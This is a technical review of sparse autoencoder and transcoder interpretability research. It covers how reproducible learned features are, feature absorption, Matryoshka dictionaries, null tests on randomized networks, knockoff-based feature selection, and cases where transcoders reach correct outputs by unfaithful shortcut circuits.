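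Huang and colleagues traced the losses to features that ranked barely high enough for TopK to select them. A small change in wording could push such a feature below a competing one, even if the meaning stayed the same. Training the SAE to preserve the ranking across paraphrases raised the survival rate of rare features on new texts by about 9 percentage points. TopK's selection method is therefore partly responsible for the losses, which may explain why Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that JumpReLU, which has a separate threshold for each feature, did better at high L0.

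### Training the dictionary again

If a dictionary found the model's true units, training it again from a different random starting point should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on SAEs trained on the same data in the same order. They paired the features of two SAEs so that the pairs were as similar as possible. They counted a pair as shared if its two encoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction) and its two decoder vectors did too.

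Two SAEs with about 32,000 features each, trained in separate runs on the same MLP layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 features each shared only 30%. Across nine runs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of one SAE's features appeared in none of the others. Many of these unmatched features were readable, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

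A larger study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026), had more encouraging results. It trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with about 16,000 features. On average, a feature from one run reappeared in about 75% of the others. The study classed 52% of features as stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% as unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

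The two studies used different models, layers and dictionary sizes, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the decoder vectors, so their higher figure doesn't contradict the earlier ones. Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap fell as dictionaries grew. This is a concern for dictionaries with millions of features, though neither study tested any that large.

The type of SAE also matters, as Gerasimov and colleagues found when they compared several types at a similar L0:

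| SAE type | L0 | Unexplained variance | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, penalty on total activation | 62 | 16.7% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 12.4% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 11.6% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 10.8% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The dictionary types that reconstruct better are less stable, so choosing a dictionary by reconstruction error alone tends to favor a less reproducible one. Longer training helped TopK only up to a point, and about 8% of its features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

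Removing unstable features did less damage to both reconstruction and next-word prediction than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Automatic descriptions mentioned word fragments for 39% of unstable features, compared with 11% of stable ones.

Individual unstable features differed from run to run, but together they occupied nearly the same subspace, meaning the same set of directions and their combinations. In an artificial test, Gerasimov and colleagues placed 20 known features in a single plane. Different runs found the plane but divided it up differently. Some of the disagreement between runs may therefore come from describing the same subspace with different sets of directions. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

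### Dictionaries of different sizes

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* whether larger dictionaries approach a canonical set of units, meaning a set that is unique and complete and whose units cannot be broken down further.

Smaller sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are incomplete, as one study showed by moving features from a larger GPT-2 SAE into a smaller one. Some of these features reduced the smaller SAE's error, so they supplied information it had lacked. In one comparison, 657 of the 1,536 features in the larger SAE had no close match among the 768 in the smaller one. One of the 657 responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE's error was unusually high wherever the phrase activated that feature.

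In larger dictionaries, the sparsity penalty can favour features that don't match the model's own representations. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes separately. A small dictionary can use six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one can use nine features, one per combination, with only one active at a time. The penalty favours the nine features, even though the model does not represent "blue square" as a single unit.

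To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they called a meta-SAE, on the decoder vectors of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 features. The meta-SAE had 2,304 units and used an average of four to describe each feature. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into units for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's units, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

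This shows that many features resemble combinations of more general ones, but the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors. The rest might include whatever is specific to Einstein. Breaking the Einstein feature into parts also doesn't show that the model assembles it from them. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task, since no size they tested gave a canonical list of features.

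### Numbers on a circle

Some concepts are hard to represent as a list of separate directions. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen) discusses evidence from Kantamneni and colleagues that transformers place numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs for addition instead show the lookup features that Ameisen and colleagues found.

One turn of such a helix can represent the last digit of a number. The ten digits are spaced 36 degrees apart around a circle, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. Adding the angles gives 540 degrees, which is a full turn plus 180, the position of 5. The same rule gives the last digit of any sum.

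In Haiku's dictionary, one lookup feature covers the last digits 6 and 9, another covers 7 and 8, and both feed a feature that promotes answers ending in 5. There are 100 ordered pairs of last digits, ten for each possible final digit of the sum. A table of these pairs gives the right answers but doesn't show the single rule behind them.

Sparsity helps explain why a dictionary would learn such a table. Four features, pointing up, down, left and right, are enough to reconstruct any point on the circle. Eight of the ten digits would need two of these features active and the other two would need one, for an average of 1.8. Ten features, one for each digit, reconstruct every digit perfectly with only one active at a time.

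*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports a small saving of this kind in SAEs trained on points from a circle. It also raises the possibility that a dictionary could use capacity to divide up a common shape instead of learning rarer concepts.

Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe transcoders as "shattering" the model's geometry, because training preserves information but not the relations between values. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), however, SAE features for years and days of the week each cover a small region, overlap with their neighbours, and together reconstruct the original shape. An analyst who reads one feature at a time won't see that shape, even though it is still in the dictionary as a whole.

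### Can different descriptions all be true?

A common reply to these findings is that one computation can have many correct descriptions, just as a street map and a regional map of the same city can both be accurate. Paulo and Belrose similarly recommend treating SAE features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than as the list of features the model truly uses. If this view is right, having many descriptions makes a model harder to understand but doesn't make any particular description false.

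The reply works well for feature splitting. "This token starts with L" and "this token starts with a capital L" can both be true, and each may be useful for a different question. The reply also works for features that divide a shared subspace differently, provided the analyst makes claims about the subspace rather than about one feature in it. Claims about groups of features can be even more robust. The Texas step in the Dallas example appeared in both Haiku and Gemma 2, even though their dictionaries were trained separately.

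Correcting the label works less well for absorption. An analyst could change "starts with S" to "starts with S, except 'short'", which would describe the feature accurately. But the exception is only in the dictionary, because the experiment on the "starts with S" direction showed that the model doesn't represent the first letter of "short" differently.

The reply also doesn't justify the mixed features that a low L0 produces. The artificial data was built from distinct properties, so a feature that combines them misdescribes the source. The combined feature gives better reconstruction, but this shows only that the error is useful when few features may be active. The same argument should apply to a language model to the extent that the model itself has distinct features, a hypothesis these experiments don't establish.

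In the addition case, a lookup feature can accurately describe which digits lead to which answer, and the circle can accurately describe how the digits relate. The two descriptions conflict if the analyst claims that the model adds by consulting a table and has no general rule. They also lead to different predictions if someone moves the model's representation of 6 partway towards 7. If the model adds using the circle, the sum should shift proportionally. A table has no entry for a value between 6 and 7, so it gives no basis for a prediction without further assumptions.

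### Matryoshka dictionaries

Ameisen and colleagues suggest that dictionaries should hold concepts at several levels of generality at once. The best-known attempt is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. Its features are in a fixed order, and training requires the first few to reconstruct the activation on their own, then a larger group, and so on up to the full dictionary:

$$L = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \beta_j \,\lVert x - \hat x^{(j)} \rVert^2$$

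Here $\hat x^{(j)}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m_j$ features, and $\beta_j$ is the weight given to that group.

This increases the loss from absorption. Suppose the smallest group contains the "starts with S" feature but not the "short" feature. In the earlier notation, "short" is $g + s$, with a squared length of 2. The small group leaves an error of 2 if the general feature is off and 1 if it is on. Leaving the general feature off therefore adds an extra $\beta_1$ to the loss on every such token, so training turns it on if $\beta_1$ exceeds the penalty for keeping one more feature active.

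A dictionary can be free of absorption and still omit weak details. *HiPACE* (2026) derives when a specific feature is active in an idealised Matryoshka SAE whose general feature is already correct. If the specific feature adds a component of length $\alpha$, activating it reduces the squared error by $\alpha^2$ and adds a penalty of $\lambda$, so it is active only if $\alpha^2 > \lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a detail of length 0.3 would reduce the error by only 0.09, so the dictionary would leave it out.

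*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) summarises tests on Gemma 2 2B in which Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption and splitting than other types, with competitive reconstruction. They were also usually among the best at finding and removing specific concepts. But different runs of nested training can still learn different features. In the stability comparison, the hierarchical TopK SAE, which uses nested limits on the number of active features, had fewer unstable features than ordinary TopK but still had some.

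In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) examined six types of SAE trained on image data. Matryoshka versions reduced ordinary absorption, but a softer form remained, in which the general feature stayed on but tended to weaken as the specific one grew stronger. An image that clearly shows a tennis racket could therefore activate the "tennis" feature less than an image in which the racket is harder to make out. An analyst who checked only whether features were on or off would miss this.

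Most of the hierarchies were also shallow. Only the version with nested limits on active features regularly went beyond two levels. One of its hierarchies grouped birds and then divided chickens into roosters, hens and eggs, though it also classed angels as birds. The version with nested dictionary sizes, defined by the formula above, learned mostly abstract features. Another method explicitly built in parent and child features, but the children were often more abstract than their parents or had no clear meaning. The results were similar across three image encoders but may not carry over to text.

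Even a good set of general and specific features doesn't show which specific features belong under which general ones. *Tree SAE* (2026) points out that earlier hierarchical SAEs learn features without identifying the relations between them, so researchers have to infer the hierarchy afterwards by checking which features are active together.

These studies all concern SAEs. In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, Nanda and Lindsey listed as an open question whether Matryoshka training would give CLTs more interpretable features and graphs. Training CLTs already takes a lot of computation, and Matryoshka training would add more, since every nested group would need its own reconstruction of every layer's MLP output.

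## Whether dictionaries find structure where there is none

A feature dictionary trained on a language model nearly always yields features that look meaningful. To judge how strongly these features indicate real structure in the model, a researcher needs to know how often the same procedure yields such features when there is nothing to find. To measure this, the researcher runs a null test, which applies the procedure to a system that lacks the mechanism or replaces part of the procedure with random numbers, and compares the scores with the original ones. If the scores are about the same, a good score is not evidence of the mechanism.

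### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional content. The neuroscientists had deliberately left out a correction for multiple comparisons, as many studies did then. If each of 10,000 spots has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, about 500 will pass even though none responds to anything.

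*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, argues that interpretability research has similar problems. It uses "dead salmon" for any case where a full analysis produces an explanation of a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. Its simplest example uses BERT, an older language model, with random weights. Some directions in the model's activations correlate with whether a film review is positive, and a probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) predicts the sentiment better than chance.

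Correcting for multiple comparisons would remove the correlations. The probe's success is harder to put down to luck, because the words of a review carry information about its sentiment and random layers can pass some of it on. The paper therefore recommends comparing a result with those from randomized networks as well as with guessing. If the method scores $T$ on the real network and $T_1, \dots, T_B$ on $B$ randomized ones, the p-value is

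$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B+1}$$

With 100 randomized networks, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or just under 1%.

Several apparently strong results look weaker when compared with randomized models. Sentiment probes on every layer of the trained BERT easily beat guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomized copies. Part-of-speech probes did significantly better than this baseline only in the middle layers.

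In a third experiment, probes on Pythia-160M predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, already explained about 45% of the variation. With random layers, this fell to about 38% by the end of the network, and trained layers did significantly better. A researcher has to subtract the random baseline from the score to find what the trained layers contribute.

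Researchers can run two kinds of null test on a feature dictionary, because the dictionary is itself a trained network. They can randomize the language model and train a dictionary on it as usual, or keep the trained language model and randomize part of the dictionary.

### Dictionaries for random networks

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, an early Anthropic paper on SAEs, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a dictionary on a one-layer transformer with random weights. Many of its features responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary subsets of LaTeX or code that the researchers could not make sense of. They concluded that training had given the real model's activations a richer structure than the token distribution alone would.

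Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the test on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the residual stream of each trained model and of several altered versions:

- In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights.
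- Another version was the same but kept the trained token embeddings.
- A third was the model as it stood before any training.
- As a control, they kept the trained model but fed it fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word never had the same vector twice.

To score interpretability, a language model described 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE. It then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text had activated the feature.

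For Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomized models overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and randomized models was wider for the smallest models. The randomized models were also closer to the trained one than to the control on reconstruction measures. Training some of the SAEs on ten times as much text gave similar results.

One measure did separate the trained models from the random ones. Heap and colleagues took the texts that activated a feature most strongly and calculated how widely its activity was spread over different tokens:

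$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on token $t$. A feature active only on "papers" has an entropy $H$ of 0 bits, and one whose activity is spread evenly over eight tokens has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if features in later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the randomized models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

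The trained model stood out because some of its features combined high entropy with a good interpretability score. Features of the randomized models tended to score worse the more tokens they responded to. High entropy alone does not distinguish a trained model, since the noise control had high entropy throughout.

Two sampled features show the difference. One from the trained model responded to words in phrases such as "Economic Development Authority", while one from a randomized model responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The automatic description of the "Stark" feature, "nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something", misses this simple pattern.

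A reply in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum thread about the first version of the study, offers a likely explanation for the similar scores. Single-token features are the easiest to describe and predict, so an SAE that learns many of them can score well without finding anything abstract. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* analysed 3.5 million features from five models and found that such features are concentrated in layer 0. A score that rewards them is therefore especially uninformative about later layers, where analysts look for intermediate steps of reasoning.

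### What a random network keeps from its inputs

A random network has learned nothing, but its activations still have structure. Suppose a token's vector is $x = Dz$, where $z$ lists the few concepts that are active and the columns of $D$ are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The same concepts are active in a random transformer but in different directions, so an SAE can still find them. The word "papers" always starts as the same vector, so a "papers" feature correctly describes the network's activations. The noise control removes this consistency, which may be why its features were so hard to interpret.

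Real layers are also nonlinear, and Heap and colleagues found that this may make data look sparse. They passed artificial sparse data and random noise through a small random network. SAEs could represent the sparse data with far fewer active features than the noise before the network, but the difference was much smaller afterwards. They leave open whether their results for transformers come mostly from structure that the network preserves or structure that it creates.

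The random-network test therefore shows that a dictionary can find features of the text without finding anything the model learned. This matters little for a feature that only registers a word in the prompt, but more for a supposed reasoning step, such as Texas in the Dallas example. The evidence for that step, however, comes from interventions rather than an interpretability score.

The similarity between trained and random networks may also depend on the data. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess by Karvonen and colleagues (2024), in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be rare in the way many word meanings are.

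### Recovering known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, began with artificial data whose true features they knew. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data point from about 20 of them. They then trained four types of SAE with the same number of features and an L0 of 20.

When all the true features were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of them. For BatchTopK, which selects the strongest activations across a batch of inputs, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a learned counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK, which limits activations separately for each input, recovered 99.9%. The researchers attribute this to the stricter limit, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

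In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one data point in 16 and the rarest in about one in 316,000. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7–9%. These three found the most common features and missed nearly all the rest.

These percentages count rare and common features equally. If the recovered features were exactly the most common ones, the top 8% would account for about 55% of all feature activity in the data, and the 43% that TopK recovered would account for about 99%. An SAE can therefore explain most of the variance while missing most of the features. The low recovery rates are still a serious problem for anyone looking for a rare feature.

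The artificial data may be easier than a language model's activations because its true features are independent, whereas concepts in text are correlated. It may also be harder because its features are more crowded, with 20 active in 100 dimensions. In the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B, a typical setting was 160 active features in 2,304 dimensions.

Other artificial data gives less extreme results. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs of five types on data with correlated and hierarchical features. The average cosine similarity between paired learned and true features was between 0.56 and 0.79 for nearly all the SAEs. They therefore found real structure, though their features were far from perfect matches for the true ones.

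### Dictionaries with random parts

For real activations, where nobody knows the true features, Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines by fixing part of an SAE at random values:

- **Frozen decoder:** The directions that features write are random and never change. Training still determines when each feature is active.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** The directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
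- **Frozen encoder:** The directions that features read are random. Training sets only the activation thresholds and what the features write.

The researchers compared the baselines with fully trained SAEs on four kinds of test. The first measured explained variance. The second measured interpretability by having a language model use a feature's description to predict which texts activate that feature. In the third, sparse probing, a classifier had to recognise a concept, such as a profession or a language, from the single most relevant feature. In the fourth, causal editing, they replaced some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", for example, and checked whether the model placed Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French.

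The headline results are close. Baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. But no single baseline achieved all of these scores, as the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B show:

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
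|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder scored 0.69 for probing but did badly at causal editing. The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 for causal editing and 0.66 for probing.

Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, the fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They also did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-feature probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Each dictionary had only three training runs, so a nonsignificant difference is weak evidence that two dictionaries are equally good.

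The tests are also imprecise. Chanin ran the same probing test five times on one unchanged SAE for the same layer of Gemma, and estimated that scores from two single runs must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, which is more than the headline gap of 0.03. Two other SAEBench tests did worse in his audit. Their scores could fall as training went on, and one of them gave a perfect dictionary a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

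The causal editing test has a different problem. Its score averages success at changing the chosen attribute and success at leaving the others alone, so an edit that changes nothing could score about 0.5. One frozen-decoder SAE for Llama explained none of the variance and performed exactly at chance in probing, yet it scored 0.485 for causal editing, against 0.527 for the fully trained version. At that layer, and at layer 19 of Gemma, the test provides very little information about any of the dictionaries. At layer 12 of Gemma, the scores are high enough for the soft-frozen decoder's result to be informative.

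### How much the baselines still learn

The soft-frozen decoder is much less random than its name suggests. A vector of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction $r$ can be written as

$$w = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $r$. Training is free to choose $u$. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so a learned component of 0.6 is large.

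Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any decoder vector reaching a similarity of 0.8 with a given true feature is practically zero. This rules out close alignment, but a vector could still reach about 0.6. When they raised the minimum similarity between each vector and its starting point to 0.95, the learned component could be at most 0.31. Explained variance fell to 0.69 and the causal editing score to 0.68, while the probing score stayed at 0.64.

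Both decoder baselines also train the encoder freely, and the encoder determines when a feature is active. The interpretability test measures only how well a description predicts when a feature is active, so a feature with a random decoder direction can still score well because its encoder was learned. The frozen encoder is a stricter baseline for this test. About 30% of its features scored above 0.7, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Some random directions therefore yield features that a language model can describe, though far from all do.

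The baselines still raise doubt about ordinary SAEs. After 5% of its training, most of one JumpReLU SAE's decoder vectors had barely moved from their random starting points, yet it already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end. Much of an SAE's reconstruction may therefore come from learning to combine nearly random directions.

These results don't show that trained features are false. Suppose that 90% of real features and 87% of artifacts pass a test. Passing then multiplies the odds that a feature is real by 90/87, or about 1.03, which is almost no evidence. But a feature that was credible for other reasons remains credible. Heap et al. and Korznikov et al. both describe their results as criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, and neither claims that SAEs learn nothing meaningful.

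Learned features can show a clear advantage on a more demanding task. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses SAE features to match corresponding symbols, including symbols from formal mathematics. Replacing the trained encoder with a random one made the results worse, even though both had 131,072 features and nearly the same average number active per token (about 123 for the random encoder and 128 for the trained one). The comparison isn't perfect, because 11% of the random features were never active in the calibration sample.

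All these tests used SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues say that the same baselines would work for transcoders, but they have not tested this and don't claim that the gaps would be the same size. For attribution graphs, computing replacement and completeness scores with a partly random transcoder would show how much of a score such as 0.61 depends on learned features.

### Testing individual features

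The baselines assess a dictionary as a whole, but an analyst usually wants to know which features to trust. This raises the same multiple-comparisons problem as the dead salmon study, because among tens of thousands of features, many will correlate with a concept such as sentiment by chance.

One solution is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the features selected. At a rate of 10%, a list of 100 features should contain about 10 false positives or fewer on average. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, does this with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features that serve as a built-in control group:

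1. For each feature, the method generates a knockoff. The knockoffs have the same correlations with one another as the real features do, but they contain no additional information about the label, which here is whether a film review is positive.
2. A classifier learns to predict the label from the real features and the knockoffs together.
3. Each feature gets a score $W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$, where $\beta_j$ is the weight the classifier gives the feature and $\tilde\beta_j$ is the weight it gives the knockoff.
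4. The method selects the features whose score is at least $t$, where $t$ is the smallest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

Here $q$ is the target false discovery rate. The formula works because an irrelevant feature is equally likely to get a positive or a negative score when compared with its knockoff. The number of large negative scores therefore estimates how many of the large positive ones are due to chance.

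Enkhbayar applied the method to an SAE for one layer of Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews. Estimating the correlations among all 32,768 features would have taken too much data, so he kept the 512 most active. With a 10% target, the method selected 129 of them, at a threshold of 0.158. The formula therefore allows at most 11 features with scores of −0.158 or below, since (1 + 11)/129 ≈ 0.093 and a twelfth would raise the ratio above 0.1.

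Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the features carry real information about the task and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because a feature for dates or punctuation may be real but unrelated to sentiment, in which case the method should reject it. The method may also miss relevant features whose effects are too weak to detect. Enkhbayar describes the features with the most negative scores as misleading, but some negative scores are expected by chance, and the method uses them to set its threshold.

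The guarantee also depends on how well the knockoffs imitate the real features. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, whereas SAE features are never negative and many are zero on most inputs. He tested one layer of a small model. He also used only one random seed, so the figure of 129 could change with another set of knockoffs.

Even with perfect knockoffs, the method would show only that a feature helps predict the sentiment label. Pythia could contain that information without using it to predict the next word.

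## When the replacement reaches the same answer by other steps

An attribution graph explains the original model only to the extent that the replacement model takes the same steps, a property Anthropic calls mechanistic faithfulness. The informal note *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares the problem to sorting. Many algorithms put a list in the same order, so the sorted list doesn't reveal which one produced it.

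A replacement model can have accurate reconstructions and readable features and still reach its answers by different steps from the original model. A table of every sum is always right and easy to read, but it doesn't show how a program adds by carrying digits. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that researchers judge a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) by whether its outputs match the original's, a test that can't distinguish between mechanisms that produce the same outputs. For this reason, Ameisen and colleagues also change activations in both models and compare how they respond.

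### From describing states to imitating computation

This risk grew when researchers moved from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to transcoders, though they had a good reason. Dunefsky and Chlenski explain that an SAE feature typically combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, which makes it hard to trace how one feature affects another through an MLP layer. A transcoder replaces the layer, so the connections between features become simple.

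Olah argues that SAE features that are readable and add up to the activation may be inconvenient for studying the computation, but they aren't misleading. A transcoder also implies something about how the layer computes its output from its input, and it may reach the right output by different steps. Olah writes that he underappreciated at the time how radical the change from SAEs to transcoders was.

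He also argues that the two routes can't differ too much, because a per-layer transcoder has to get from a layer's true input to its true output in a single nonlinear step. Similarly, two sorting programs whose memory matches after every step are probably running the same algorithm.

Transcoders may find a layer's real units better than SAEs do. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at once. These neurons are mostly readable, so they can serve as a known answer against which to check the features. In the middle layer, the vector each neuron writes had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the closest vector written by a transcoder feature, compared with 0.47 for an SAE. The transcoder did better in every variant they tried, including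 those that chose active features by a different rule from the model's own.

The transcoder's reconstruction error in this experiment was only 1%, yet its features were far from exact copies of the neurons. The experiment covers one layer of a very small model, so it doesn't test whether a replacement takes the right steps across several layers.

### A memorized data point

Olah built his example around a one-layer network that returns the absolute value of each number in a list. The network uses two neurons per number:

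$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Olah trained a transcoder on inputs whose entries were either zero or random numbers between −1 and 1, and it learned almost exactly the network's own features. He then made a single input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, recur in 5% of the training data. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that contributes

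$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(s\,p\cdot x - b)$$

where $s$ and $b$ are learned numbers. This feature recognises $p$ and writes $p$. The features for the first three numbers shifted so that they stayed off on this input. The transcoder had memorized a data point that the network treats like any other.

The sparsity penalty explains why. Reproducing $p$ takes three active units with the network's own features but only one with the memorization feature. If the penalty is $\lambda$ per active unit, memorizing lowers it by $2\lambda$ whenever $p$ appears. If $p$ makes up a share $r$ of the data, the average reduction is $2\lambda r$. This fits Olah's finding that the product of repetition and sparsity pressure determined whether such features formed.

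The transcoder's output on $p$ is correct, so the mistake appears only when the input changes. Suppose $s = 1$ and $b = 2$, and the memorization feature is the only one active. If the first number falls from 1 to 0.9, the network returns (0.9, 1, 1) for the first three numbers, but the transcoder returns (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). An attribution graph would show each of the three inputs contributing to all three outputs, although the network handles each input independently.

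Language models memorize some of their training data, and a faithful transcoder should have features for that. But a memorization feature looks the same whether the model memorized the text or only the transcoder did.

### Matching the Jacobian

Olah's proposed repair uses the Jacobian, the matrix of how much each output changes for a small change in each input. For the first three numbers at $p$, the network and the transcoder in the example above have the Jacobians

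$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{T}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Jacobian matching adds the squared difference between the matrices to the training loss. Six entries differ by 1, so the penalty here is 6. Computing the full matrices for a large layer would be extremely expensive, but training can estimate the difference from random vectors $v$ whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1:

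$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{T}}\rVert_F^2 = \mathbb{E}_v \,\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}v - J_{\text{T}}v\rVert^2$$

In Olah's network, this removed the memorization feature, although the features for the first three numbers remained slightly distorted.

One drawback of the repair is that a transcoder can exploit the training objective by learning features with large weights and a strongly negative bias. These features change quickly with the input, which alters the Jacobian, but they are barely active and so may add little to the sparsity penalty. A penalty that counts active features, instead of adding up their strengths, reduces the benefit of learning them.

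Superposition also means that matching the layer's Jacobian perfectly may be undesirable. If the model spreads one feature over ten neurons, the Jacobian includes that feature's effect and nine weaker effects from other things those neurons represent. Olah thinks an explanation should leave out the weaker effects, which he regards as a blur. He asks readers to treat all his claims as preliminary and low-confidence.

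### A two-step circuit reduced to one

A CLT has more freedom than a per-layer transcoder because its features can write directly to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, shows the consequences in a hand-built network. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true when a differs from b and c differs from d. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false.

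The first MLP layer checks the two pairs with four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1)$$
$$g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

The second layer combines the results:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

For the inputs 1, −1, 1, −1, the first layer gives e = 1 and g = 1, while f and h are zero, so i = 2 − 1 = 1. If c changes to −1, it equals d, so g falls to zero and i = 1 − 1 = 0. The answer depends on the second layer using the first layer's output.

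The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed both layers perfectly with about two active features per input, all in the first layer. These features produced the second layer's output through their extra decoder vectors.

The CLT used eight features, which together worked as a lookup table. Four corresponded to the four combinations of inputs that make the whole expression true, and set the intermediate and final values at once. The other four each detected a pair whose members were equal and cancelled the values that no longer applied. An attribution graph of this CLT would show the inputs leading straight to the answer, with e, f, g and h as by-products. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network also reconstructed it perfectly, but their second-layer features read e, f, g and h, as the real second layer does.

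Olah's sorting argument doesn't rule out different steps here, because the CLT reproduces the network's state after every layer but doesn't compute the second layer's output from that state.

### Why extra decoders are almost free

Training favors the shortcut because of how the loss counts features. Some CLTs limit only the number of active features, so a feature that writes to many layers still counts once. The loss that Anthropic uses also depends on the length of a feature's decoder vectors, but it concatenates them first. A feature with two decoder vectors of length 1 therefore has a joint length of √2 ≈ 1.41, while two separate features with one such vector each have a total length of 2. For N layers, the lengths are √N for one feature and N for separate features.

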